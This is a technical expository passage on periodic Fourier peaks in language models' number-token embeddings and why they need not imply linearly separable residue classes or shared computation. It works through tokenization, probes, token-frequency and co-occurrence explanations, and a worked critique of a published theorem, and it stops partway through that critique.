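# Whether Shared Fourier Structure in Learned Representations Implies Shared Computation

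## Number embeddings, their spectra, and what "shared" can mean

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector learned during training, called the token embedding. When a vocabulary contains whole numbers as tokens, researchers can put their embeddings in counting order and apply a Fourier transform, the standard tool for finding repetition in a sequence. They keep finding patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, in models of very different design. It is much less clear what this agreement shows about the computations inside the models.

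The question arose from small networks trained on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, as with hours on a clock. *Grokking* (Power, Burda et al., 2022) found the numbers arranged in a circle in such a network's output weights, and *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) explained how such a network adds by rotating around circles. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu et al., 2024) then found periodic embeddings in pretrained language models. According to *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026), researchers have "broadly interpreted" such findings as evidence that predicting the next token teaches a model structured representations of number.

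### Tokens for the numbers from 0 to 999

Most vocabularies come from byte pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. The resulting set of number tokens is irregular. Singh and Strouse (2024) show in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3's vocabulary has a token for 710 but none for 711. Nearly all multiples of 10 have a token, but they saw no other clear structure. OpenAI's later tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 removed the irregularity by including every string of one, two or three digits.

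Meta's Llama 3 models inherit this arrangement. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), their vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes 100,000 from OpenAI's tokenizer library and adds 28,000 for languages other than English. Before any merging, a fixed pattern cuts the text into pieces, and merges never cross a cut. *Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026) describes the part of the pattern that handles digits, which takes at most three at a time. No token can therefore contain more than three digits, and 8302080 is split from the left into 830, 208 and 0. Of the 1,110 strings of one to three digits, 1,000 are the ordinary spellings of the integers from 0 to 999, and the other 110 have leading zeros, like 007.

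Much of the later evidence relies on a thousand consecutive numbers each having their own embedding, which is the result of an engineering choice. The first two generations of Llama gave each digit its own token, so they have no single embedding for 47. Other vocabularies have single tokens for only some of the numbers below 1,000. Fu and colleagues count 819 in GPT-2 and 877 in Mamba-2.8B, which is not a transformer. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 520 in a larger GPT-2, which they give as its largest single-token number. Since the later count for that model is also 819, 520 is presumably where the consecutive run ends.

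The token embedding of the number n, written e(n), is a list of d real numbers, where d is 1,024 in the models that Fu and colleagues trained and 16,384 in the largest Llama 3 model. Its values are normally random when training starts. The tokens for 47 and 48 are arbitrary symbols, and the vocabulary does not encode that 48 comes after 47 or that both spellings begin with a 4. Any order among their embeddings therefore comes from training.

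### The Fourier transform of an embedding table

Take one coordinate of the embedding and write down its value for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1. This gives an ordinary sequence of N values, and the discrete Fourier transform measures how strongly the sequence resembles a wave of each frequency. Applied to all d coordinates at once, the transform is

F_ν = N^(−1/2) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn), where the sum runs over n = 0, …, N − 1 and ν = k/N for k = 0, …, N − 1.

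The frequency ν is the number of cycles per step along the number line, so the wave repeats every 1/ν numbers. For example, ν = 0.1 means a period of 10. The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so the transform can detect a wave wherever it starts. F_ν is a vector of d complex numbers, one per coordinate. Its power, ‖F_ν‖², is the sum of their squared magnitudes. A Fourier peak at period T means that the power at frequency 1/T is higher than the power at neighbouring frequencies.

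The spectrum is easy to compute by hand when N = 4 and the embedding has a single coordinate, with e = (1, −1, 1, −1). The factor N^(−1/2) is then ½, and there are four frequencies to check.

| ν | Period | exp(−2πiνn) for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Products with e(n) | F_ν | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (constant) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 1, −i, −1, i | 1, i, −1, −i | 0 | 0 |
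| 1/2 | 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 4/3 | 1, i, −1, −i | 1, −i, −1, i | 0 | 0 |

All the power is at period 2 because the sequence only alternates. The total power, 4, equals the sum of the squared entries of e. With the factor N^(−1/2), the transform redistributes the squared length of any table over frequencies without changing the total.

Because embeddings are real numbers, ν and 1 − ν always have equal power, so plots usually show only half of the frequency range. A pattern that repeats every ten numbers need not be a smooth wave, so it can have power at every multiple of 1/10 up to 9/10. Leaving out the mirror images, these frequencies correspond to periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues report peaks near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the layer outputs of GPT-2-XL, and all four could in principle belong to one pattern in the last digit. Over a range of 1,000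 numbers, periods of 2, 5 and 10 fall exactly on available frequencies because they divide 1,000, whereas a period of 3 falls between 333/1000 and 334/1000 and its power spreads over the neighbouring frequencies.

The spectrum also depends on the order of the numbers, and the ordinary transform uses counting order. Modulo 5, the successive powers of 2, starting from 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4, 3. In that order, multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents: 2 × 4 = 2¹ × 2² = 2³, which leaves remainder 3. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies this to transformers trained on modular multiplication. Their embeddings have power at many frequencies under the ordinary transform, but at only a few under a transform suited to multiplication. The absence of a peak in the ordinary spectrum therefore does not rule out structure.

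Lastly, because power is a sum over coordinates, two tables can have identical spectra and quite different geometry. A spectrum shows how much of the variation in a table has a given period, but not which directions in the d-dimensional space that variation lies along, or what else varies along those directions.

### Residue classes, circles and linear probes

A residue class modulo T is the set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T. Modulo 2 there are two classes, the even and the odd numbers. Modulo 10 a number's last digit determines its class, so the numbers from 0 to 999 fall into ten classes of a hundred each.

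Two dimensions are enough to encode a number modulo T. Put n at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

on a circle of radius 1. With T = 10 each step along the number line is a turn of 36 degrees, ten steps bring one back to the start, and 3, 13 and 23 all land on the same spot at 108 degrees. The spectrum of such a table has its power at frequency 1/10 and its mirror image 9/10, and nowhere else. With T = 2 the sine is always zero and the circle shrinks to an alternation between 1 and −1, which is the sequence in the table above.

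A linear classifier can recover the class from the circle. It has a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c for each class c, and for an input x it picks the class with the highest score w_c · x + b_c. If w_c is the point on the circle for class c and every constant is zero, the score of class c for the number n is cos(2π(n − c)/T), which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when n belongs to class c. For n = 23 and T = 10, class 3 scores 1, classes 2 and 4 score about 0.81, and class 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

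In a trained model, nobody knows in advance whether suitable weights exist, so researchers look for them with a linear probe. They freeze the embeddings, train a linear classifier to predict n mod T from e(n) on some of the numbers, and test it on the rest. Testing on held-out numbers is essential because, with 1,000 numbers in 1,024 dimensions, a linear classifier can generally fit any labelling of the training numbers, even a random one. Fu and colleagues therefore divide the data into ten parts, hold out each part in turn, and report Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. They also use a circular probe, which is stricter about shape because it has to find a two-dimensional projection in which the classes lie at separate angles.

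The classifiers are restricted to linear ones because a network's layers act on vectors largely by multiplying them with matrices, so the next layer could extract in one step any property that a linear probe can find. A sufficiently flexible classifier might compute part of the property itself, so its success would reveal less about how the embeddings are organised.

The circle also makes addition modulo 10 convenient, because numbers can be added by adding their angles. For example, 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles sum to 540 degrees, which is 180 after removing a full turn, the position of 5. Neither embedding contains that sum, so a later part of the network has to combine the two points. It could use the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, which requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's. A model could have the same circle in its embedding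 table and never perform this computation.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

At least three claims are easy to conflate when inferring that models do arithmetic in the same way from the fact that they have the same Fourier peaks.

Fu and colleagues use the term spectral convergence for agreement between the Fourier spectra of different models' number embeddings. This is a claim about the embedding tables alone, so it can be supported without having any model answer a question. One computes the transform for each model over a comparable range of numbers, puts the results on a common scale (Fu and colleagues divide by the median power across frequencies), and checks whether the peaks fall at the same periods.

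Whether residue classes can be read linearly is a question about geometry, and answering it requires testing a linear probe on held-out numbers. Fu and colleagues call it geometric convergence when different models pass this test. Their main finding is that models can converge spectrally without converging geometrically, since some have the spectral peaks even though a linear probe does no better than chance. The peaks therefore don't establish that the residue classes are linearly readable.

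A probe is also not enough to show that the model computes with these directions, which is a causal claim. Its success shows that the information is present, but the model's later layers may not use it. One of the circular networks that started this line of work is a small-scale example. Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies in its embedding, but only five appeared to matter in its later parts, and they classed the periodicity as "suggestive evidence".

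Showing that a model uses a Fourier component requires a causal intervention, which changes part of the model's internal state and tests whether the output changes as predicted. The prediction should be specific. Suppose a model gets the parity of a sum from period-2 directions and the approximate size from elsewhere. Deleting the period-2 component should then produce answers of about the right size that are often odd when they should be even, and deleting another component of similar strength should not have that effect. If the model gets worse at everything, the experiment reveals little about the mechanism. A successful intervention supports a claim only about the model, task and components tested, so a second model with the same spectral peaks needs its own experiment.

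Even if two models both pass, whether their computation is shared depends on the level of description, because they can follow the same steps in outline but differ in detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a common algorithm at an abstract level. Yet its review of earlier work notes that changing the training settings gave different circuits, and that simple feed-forward networks used about half as many frequencies as the modulus, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. For the modulus of 113 in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment, that would be 56 frequencies, compared with five in their transformer. The two kinds of network share a computation if it is described as "adding with waves," but not if the description must predict what happens when a particular frequency is deleted.

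## Why so many models show peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10

Fu and colleagues compared the spectra of number embeddings across three groups of models and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model.

The first group consists of transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at every earlier token. They range in size from GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, and include Llama 3, Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In the second group, Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and xLSTM compress earlier text into a state of fixed size, and Kimi-Linear replaces most of its attention with a form that works similarly to these models and needs less computation.

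GloVe and FastText make up the third group. These older methods give each word one fixed vector and have no further layers, so they cannot perform addition. GloVe fits its vectors to counts of which words appear near each other. FastText builds a word's vector by summing vectors for fragments of its spelling, so 147 and 247 may resemble each other partly because they end in the same characters. GloVe is the clearer case because it doesn't use spelling.

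Fu and colleagues also found the same peaks without a model. They counted how often each number token occurs in a training corpus, treated each count as the token's one-dimensional embedding, and computed the spectrum. Since a list of counts doesn't compute anything, the peaks alone don't indicate a procedure for arithmetic.

### How closely the models agree

Models could have the same three peaks and still differ everywhere else in the spectrum. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) measured the agreement in more detail across eight language models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. It began with representational similarity analysis, which can compare models whose embeddings have different numbers of coordinates. The method measures how similar every pair of embeddings is within each model, then tests whether pairs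 that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. For every pair of models, number embeddings scored higher than a random sample of 1,000 tokens, although some Phi models agreed less well with the rest.

Štefánik and colleagues then listed the strongest frequencies in each model's number embeddings. The top 63 were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 after seeing the results, because it was the largest cutoff that gave perfect agreement. Beyond about 250 frequencies, the models agreed more closely on random tokens than on numbers. Still, choosing the cutoff afterwards cannot explain such a close match. A thousand numbers give 500 frequencies above zero, not counting mirror images, and two random sets of 63 would share only about eight.

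The cause of the match is less clear. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that close agreement could be evidence that the representation results from the models' architecture and optimization rather than from coincidence. But their eight models also all assign a single token to each number from 0 to 999, and all learned mainly from English text. The peaks in the bare counts show that the text alone could explain at least part of the agreement.

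### Round numbers and token frequency

People write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than nearby numbers such as 49 and 203, for example in prices, percentages and estimates. This would explain why GPT-3's vocabulary has a token for nearly every multiple of 10.

An invented example, much simpler than any real corpus, shows how this habit leads to peaks. Suppose that each number from 0 to 999 has an embedding with one coordinate, equal to h for multiples of 10 and 0 for all other numbers. The transform at frequency ℓ/10, for a whole number ℓ, is then a sum over the hundred multiples of 10. The wave completes a whole number of cycles between one multiple and the next, so each term equals h and the terms add up:

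F_{ℓ/10} = 100h/√1000, which gives a power of (100h)²/1000 = 10h².

At all other available frequencies, the hundred terms are spaced evenly around a circle and sum to zero. Apart from the constant term at frequency zero, the spectrum therefore consists of equal peaks at 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 9/10.

This embedding is nevertheless almost useless for finding a number's last digit. The coordinate has only two values, so any classifier must give the same answer for all 900 numbers at 0, and that answer is right for at most 100 of them. The classifier can also be right for the 100 numbers at h, which all have last digit 0. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Chance is 10%, so Cohen's κ is at most (0.2 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 11%.

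Numbers ending in 5 are also common in text. The example can include them by adding h to every multiple of 5, which gives 2h to numbers ending in 0, h to numbers ending in 5, and 0 to the rest.

| Frequency | Period | Power if only multiples of 10 stand out | Power if multiples of 5 also stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 10h² | 10h² |
| 2/10 | 5 | 10h² | 90h² |
| 3/10 | 3⅓ | 10h² | 10h² |
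| 4/10 | 2.5 | 10h² | 90h² |
| 5/10 | 2 | 10h² | 10h² |
| Any other above zero, up to 1/2 | | 0 | 0 |

The second spectrum looks richer, with tall peaks at periods 5 and 2.5 and lower ones at 10 and 2. But the sequence behind it has only three distinct values, which limits a probe's accuracy to 30%. Real counts also vary for many other reasons, so a probe does worse on them than on either example. When Fu and colleagues gave a probe only the frequency of each number in their corpus, its accuracy stayed at chance for every modulus they tried.

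Token frequency can explain the peaks in trained models only if training transfers it to the embeddings, which could happen through the size of the training updates. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, analysed small networks under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In their equations, the rate at which a token's embedding changes includes the token's probability of occurring as a factor, so the embedding of a number that occurs twice as often moves twice as fast, all else being equal. Language models usually train with optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale updates according to the recent size of the gradients, so this proportionality may not hold exactly for them.

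Next-token prediction can produce these peaks more directly in models that use one embedding table for both input and output, as the models trained by Fu and colleagues do. Such a model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's embedding with the model's final internal vector. To predict 50 more often than 51 across ordinary contexts, it generally needs to give 50 the higher score. The simplest way to do this is for the embeddings to have a direction along which common and rare numbers differ. A plot of each number's position along that direction would repeat the peaks in the counts.

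Fu and colleagues provide direct evidence that number frequency alone can produce the peaks. They replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall number frequencies, and a transformer trained on that text still showed the peaks. They also found that the spectrum of an LSTM, a recurrent network, closely resembles the spectrum of the counts. These results don't show that frequency is the only source of the peaks in a model trained on ordinary text, where numbers also appear in meaningful contexts.

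### Co-occurrence that depends on distance

Periodic embeddings can also come from which words appear together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) proves this for word embeddings such as GloVe and word2vec, which learn only from pairs of nearby words. Its main examples are months and years.

Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j appear near each other. The theory starts from the matrix

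M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)).

An entry of M is zero if two words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, and positive if they appear together more often. Karkada and colleagues build on an earlier result to treat training as a search for vectors whose inner products match M as closely as possible.

The crucial assumption is that P_ij equals P_i P_j times a function of the distance between the words. For months, this means that January and March co-occur as often as June and August do, after adjusting for how common each month is. This property is called translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same number of steps makes no difference. Every entry of M is then a function C(d) of the distance d alone.

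Now take L words spaced equally around a ring, like the months. Assume also that M has no negative eigenvalues and that the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly. The proposition concerns the principal components of the embeddings, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, in decreasing order. It states that these components are Fourier modes. For each whole number k of cycles around the ring, word j has the coordinates

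√(2λ_k/L) cos(2πkj/L) and √(2λ_k/L) sin(2πkj/L),

where λ_k is the Fourier transform of C at k cycles. (If L is even, the fastest wave has only a cosine, with a smaller factor.)

Because each row of M is the row above it shifted by one place, multiplying M by the wave w_j = exp(2πikj/L) gives a vector whose entry i is Σ_j C(i − j) w_j. This sum equals λ_k w_i because shifting a wave only multiplies it by a constant. Every wave is therefore an eigenvector of M, and the principal components come from these eigenvectors.

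The four seasons make a small example, again with invented numbers. Let M be 1 for a season with itself, ½ for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Principal components ignore the average, so we subtract the mean of each row, which is ½. This leaves ½ for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −½ for opposites. These are the inner products of the corners of a square centred on the origin, with each corner at distance 1/√2 from it. The seasons therefore lie in order around a circle, even though nothing in the training procedure specifies a circle.

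Real text comes close to meeting the assumption. Karkada and colleagues measured M on English Wikipedia and found that the entries for pairs of different months fall off roughly exponentially with the time between the months. Word embeddings trained on the same text put the months on a circle in calendar order, and so do the internal vectors of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. May sits slightly out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb.

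Years lie on a line with two ends, so the proposition for rings doesn't cover them. Karkada and colleagues derive a similar result for an exponential fall-off, in which the components are still waves but no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the range. The embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars, where many Wikipedia articles concentrate on a few years and weaken the symmetry.

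The circle of months doesn't require any text in which two months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M between two months to zero, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so these words fix each month's place in the year. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This kind of structure can therefore come from the vocabulary as a whole, and deleting the sentences most obviously related to it from a corpus may not remove it.

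### Other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument from shifts around a ring to other symmetry groups. A symmetry group is a set of reversible rearrangements in which performing one after another always gives a member of the set. If every rearrangement in a finite group leaves M unchanged, and each word corresponds to exactly one member of the group, then the coordinates of the embeddings are entries of the group's irreducible representations. A representation replaces each rearrangement with a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements, and it is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller representations. For shifts around a ring, these matrices are the single complex numbers exp(2πikj/L), so the Fourier modes are a special case.

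In a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia, the average co-occurrence at each distance accounts for 87% of the variation between pairs of months. Storan and colleagues also tested a symmetry that is not a simple ring, using 371 chorales by Bach with chords in place of words. The 24 major and minor triads are symmetric under transposition, which moves every chord by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor. A version of M that exactly obeys these symmetries accounts for 82% of the variation in the real M. The theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords. After a rotation to line them up, the learned embeddings match this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

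The fit is looser for stars and other celestial objects, whose symmetry is rotation of the sky. Embeddings trained on four astronomy books match the objects' true positions with a cosine similarity of 0.55. The theory seems to work better the more closely the data follow the symmetry, so it helps explain how unrelated learning methods can arrive at the same geometry.

### From months to numbers

The theory needs a further step to explain numbers, because co-occurrence that falls off exponentially with distance does not produce a peak at period 10. Karkada and colleagues treat number lines, like historical years, as sequences with open ends. For such sequences, they find that the wave with frequency k has amplitude √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), where σ sets how far the co-occurrence reaches. This amplitude shrinks steadily as the frequency rises, so the strongest waves would span the whole range of numbers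 and the weakest would be the alternation between odd and even. Yet trained models have a peak at that alternation, which has period 2.

An isolated peak requires some extra attraction between numbers that are 2, 5 or 10 apart. Two idealised mechanisms could produce one at period 10. In one, M equals c whenever two numbers have the same last digit and 0 otherwise, so 13 attracts 23 just as 10 attracts 20. M then depends only on the distance between the numbers, and the resulting embeddings give each last digit its own position, so a linear classifier could identify the digit perfectly.

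Alternatively, suppose that only round numbers attract each other, so that M equals c when both numbers are multiples of 10 and 0 otherwise. This breaks translation symmetry, because 13 and 23 are as far apart as 10 and 20 but no longer attract each other. A single coordinate that equals √c for multiples of 10 and 0 for all other numbers reproduces this matrix exactly. This is the earlier round-number example, where accuracy cannot exceed 20%.

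Both matrices produce equal peaks at every harmonic of 1/10 and no power at any other nonzero frequency, so we cannot tell from the spectrum which kind of co-occurrence produced it. Real text probably contains both, since people list round numbers together but also write sequences such as 1, 11, 21. The tests on months, years, places, chords and stars do not settle how much each kind contributes to the embeddings of ordinary numbers.

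### A common cause, and what it leaves unexplained

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text written by people who count in tens. The models therefore encounter similar token frequencies and co-occurrences for numbers, which would likely produce similar peaks even if their later layers compute differently. Finding the peaks in two models is thus weak evidence that they share a computation. Finding them in ten more models trained on similar text adds little, because the same text statistics would affect those models too.

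Fu and colleagues call the agreement convergent evolution, the biological term for unrelated organisms developing similar traits under similar pressures, as vertebrates and cephalopods did with eyes. The analogy fits the cause of the peaks better than their function. Both kinds of eye let an animal see, but the list of token counts has the same peaks as a language model and has no function.

These explanations are also incomplete. Linear probes recover the last digit almost perfectly from the embeddings of GPT-2 and Llama 3. Frequency assigns only a single value to each number, so something else must have separated the ten digit classes in those models. Co-occurrence could in principle have done so, but the proofs apply only to word embeddings. The theory matches what is observed in Gemma 2 2B but does not prove that the match should occur. A language model can also adjust its vectors to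 the context. For example, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma's vector for it moves towards its proper place on the circle as it passes through the layers.

*Context Staircase* gives one reason to expect simple statistics to matter in larger networks too. Yao and colleagues show that when the initial weights are small, embeddings first reflect the relation between a token and the answer, and only later those that involve more of the context. In a network learning addition, the numbers first form an ordered line, and odd and even numbers separate later. However, the proofs concern simplified networks and have conditions beyond small initial weights.

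The assumption that M has no negative eigenvalues fails in practice. In Wikipedia text, Karkada and colleagues find about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. They show that the result still holds under a weaker assumption. Their predictions still match the frequencies and relative strengths of the waves, but usually not their absolute size.

Tokenization can also add periodic structure. Gemma 2 2B splits numbers into single digits, and its internal vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar because the years end in the same digits. The smooth decline of co-occurrence with distance does not predict this hundred-year period.

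Yao and colleagues found that small networks, even when trained on the same data, could learn embeddings that align with different frequencies if the random seed, which sets the initial weights, was changed. In modular addition, one of their tasks, every number is equally common and leads to every answer equally often, so these simple statistics do not favour any frequency. In ordinary text, round numbers are more common whatever the seed. This may be why language models end up with the same periods when small networks trained on arithmetic do not.

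## Why a Fourier peak does not make residue classes separable

Even if text statistics cause most of the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, the embeddings might still group numbers by last digit. A peak at period 10 shows that the average embedding differs between at least some last digits, but a linear classifier needs those averages to be far apart compared with the spread of individual embeddings around them.

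Fu and colleagues state this distinction as a theorem. Its main conclusion is right, but one half of the theorem is too strong as stated, and the proof of the other half uses embeddings with almost no visible peak. Small cases worked out by hand show both problems, and a different counting argument fixes the proof.

### Scatter between and within classes

Suppose that T divides N, so that each residue class has N/T members. Write C_r for the class with remainder r, μ_r for the mean of its embeddings, and μ for the mean of all N embeddings. Fu and colleagues borrow two matrices from discriminant analysis, a statistical method for telling groups apart that goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1936:

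S_B = (1/T) Σ_r (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) Σ_r Σ_{n in C_r} (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ

The between-class scatter S_B measures how far apart the class means are, and the within-class scatter S_W measures how far embeddings spread around the mean of their class. Both are d × d matrices because scatter can differ by direction. For a unit vector v, vᵀS_B v is the variance of the class means along v, and vᵀS_W v is the average variance within classes along v. The trace of each matrix, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the variance summed over all d coordinates.

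As a simple example, let the numbers 0 to 3 have one-dimensional embeddings e = (3, −1, 1, −3), and let T = 2. The even numbers 0 and 2 have embeddings 3 and 1, with mean 2, and the odd numbers 1 and 3 have embeddings −1 and −3, with mean −2. The overall mean is 0, and each class mean is 2 away from it, so S_B = 4. Each embedding is 1 away from its class mean, so S_W = 1.

### What the spectrum measures

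The harmonic power Φ_T is the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T−1)/T. Fu and colleagues prove that it determines the total between-class scatter, and that the rest of the spectrum determines the total within-class scatter:

Tr(S_B) = Φ_T/N

Tr(S_W) = (1/N) × (total power at all other frequencies above zero)

The proof starts from the fact that a wave with frequency ℓ/T has the same value at every member of a residue class. If n = mT + r, then exp(−2πiℓn/T) equals exp(−2πiℓr/T), because the extra mℓ cycles are whole turns. We can therefore group the terms of the transform by class. The embeddings in class r sum to (N/T)μ_r, which gives

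F_{ℓ/T} = (√N/T) Σ_r μ_r exp(−2πiℓr/T).

The individual embeddings have dropped out, and only the class means remain. Apart from a constant factor, the right-hand side is the Fourier transform of the T means. A transform of length T with the factor T^(−1/2) preserves total squared length, just as the transform of the whole table does. Adding the squared lengths over all ℓ from 0 to T − 1 therefore gives

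Σ_ℓ ‖F_{ℓ/T}‖² = (N/T) Σ_r ‖μ_r‖².

The term for ℓ = 0 is N‖μ‖², and Φ_T is what remains after subtracting it:

Φ_T = N [(1/T) Σ_r ‖μ_r‖² − ‖μ‖²].

The bracket is a mean of squares minus the square of a mean. Since the classes have equal sizes, μ is the mean of the μ_r, so the bracket equals (1/T) Σ_r ‖μ_r − μ‖², which is Tr(S_B).

The same preservation of squared length applies to all N embeddings, so their total variance around μ is the total power at frequencies above zero, divided by N. This variance also equals Tr(S_B) + Tr(S_W), because the deviations from each class mean sum to zero and the cross terms cancel. Subtracting Tr(S_B), which is Φ_T/N, gives the within-class scatter Tr(S_W) as the power outside the harmonics, divided by N.

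Both formulas hold for the four-number table. At frequency 1/2 the transform is ½(3 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 4 and the power is 16, so the between-class scatter is 16/4 = 4. At frequencies 1/4 and 3/4 the power is 2 each, so the within-class scatter is (2 + 2)/4 = 1.

The identity is exact only if T divides N and no number is missing from the range. The full range from 0 to 999 meets these conditions for periods 2, 5 and 10. For period 3, the range can end at 998 instead.

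### Zero harmonic power

Theorem 1 of Fu and colleagues has two parts:

- (i) Zero harmonic power makes S_B zero, and every linear probe for n mod T then stays at chance.
- (ii) However large a value C and however small a margin ε we choose, some range N and some embeddings have Φ_T above C while every linear classifier with T classes is right at most 1/T + ε of the time. This holds for every T from 2 upwards.

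The first claim in part (i) follows from the identity. Variances cannot be negative, so if the variances of the class means sum to zero over all coordinates, each one is zero and all the class means coincide.

The claim about linear probes does not fully follow. As a counterexample, let T = 2 and let the numbers n = 0 to 5 have embeddings e = (−1, 1, −1, 1, 2, −2). The even numbers have embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both classes have mean zero, so Φ_2 = 0. But a linear classifier that labels negative embeddings as even is right for four of the six numbers, where chance would be three.

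The gap can be much larger. Suppose that among 1,000 numbers, 499 of the 500 even ones are at −1 and the other is at 499, while 499 of the 500 odd ones are at 1 and the other is at −499. Both means are again zero, so there is no power at period 2, yet the same rule classifies 998 of the 1,000 numbers correctly.

These classifiers exist, but logistic regression, the kind of probe that Fu and colleagues use, would not find them. Logistic regression converts the scores into probabilities and looks for the weights that make the correct classes most probable overall. Its loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. When all weights and constants are zero, every class has probability 1/T, and the slope of the loss with respect to the weight vector w_c is

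(N/T)(μ − μ_c).

If all the class means are equal, this slope is zero for every class. The slopes with respect to the constants are also zero, because the classes have equal sizes. The loss is convex, so a point with zero slope is a minimum, and every other minimum gives the same probabilities. A logistic regression fitted to the whole set therefore gives every class the probability 1/T for every number, which is no better than guessing.

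Zero harmonic power also rules out perfect accuracy for any linear classifier. Suppose a linear classifier classifies every number correctly. Each member of class 0 then has a higher score for class 0 than for class 1. Because the scores are linear, the average of those members, μ_0, also has a higher score for class 0. By the same reasoning, μ_1 has a higher score for class 1. But when harmonic power is zero, μ_0 and μ_1 are the same point, which cannot have a higher score for each class than for the other.

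Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they train linear classifiers on brain scans. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* notes that such a classifier can separate two experimental conditions because their noise differs, even if their average activity patterns are identical. Suppose one class lies close to zero and the other has the same mean but a much wider spread. A threshold just above the narrow class has nearly all of that class below it and almost half of the wide class above it, so its accuracy is close to 75%. As a control, the researchers subtracted each condition's average pattern and gave the classifier what was left. Subtracting the mean of each residue class from number embeddings would remove exactly the harmonic power, so the same control could show how much of a probe's success depends on that power.

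Part (i) has a further limit that matters more in practice. It only requires the harmonic power to be above zero, which is true of every trained model, and the power can be far too small to see. In their abstract, Fu and colleagues describe "Fourier domain sparsity" as necessary for separability, which suggests that a spectrum must be concentrated at a few frequencies, but their theorem does not require this.

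For example, suppose each of 1,000 numbers has two coordinates. The first is 0.01 for even numbers and −0.01 for odd ones, and the second is random noise with variance 1. The first coordinate contributes power 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 at period 2, while the noise contributes about 1 at every frequency, with large random variations, so the spectrum has no noticeable peak at period 2. A linear classifier can still separate even and odd numbers perfectly using only the first coordinate.

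### A peak with overlapping classes

Part (ii) covers the case that matters for language models, where harmonic power is large. We can learn little from the size of Φ_T alone, because multiplying every embedding by 10 multiplies Φ_T by 100 but leaves the separability of the classes unchanged. The important part of the proof is how it arranges the embeddings.

Fu and colleagues give each number a single coordinate,

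e(n) = A(n mod T) + B⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down and A and B are positive. With T = 10, the number 347 has last digit 7 and contains 34 complete tens, so its embedding is 7A + 34B. Increasing A moves the digit classes apart, and increasing B spreads out the members of each class.

Take T = 10, N = 1,000 and A = 5. Each class has 100 members, with ⌊n/T⌋ running from 0 to 99, so class r has mean 5r + 49.5B. The second term is the same for all ten classes and cancels when we compare their means. The scatters follow from the variance of evenly spaced points:

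S_B = A²(T² − 1)/12 = 25 × 99/12 = 206.25

S_W = B²(100² − 1)/12 = 833.25B²

The between-class scatter does not depend on B, so the harmonic power is 206,250 in both of these cases. With B = 0.03, S_W is 0.75. Class 0 lies between 0 and 2.97, class 1 between 5 and 7.97, and so on, so nine thresholds in the gaps separate the classes perfectly. With B = 31, S_W is about 800,750. Each class spans more than 3,000 units, but neighbouring class means are still 5 apart, so the ranges of neighbouring classes overlap almost entirely.

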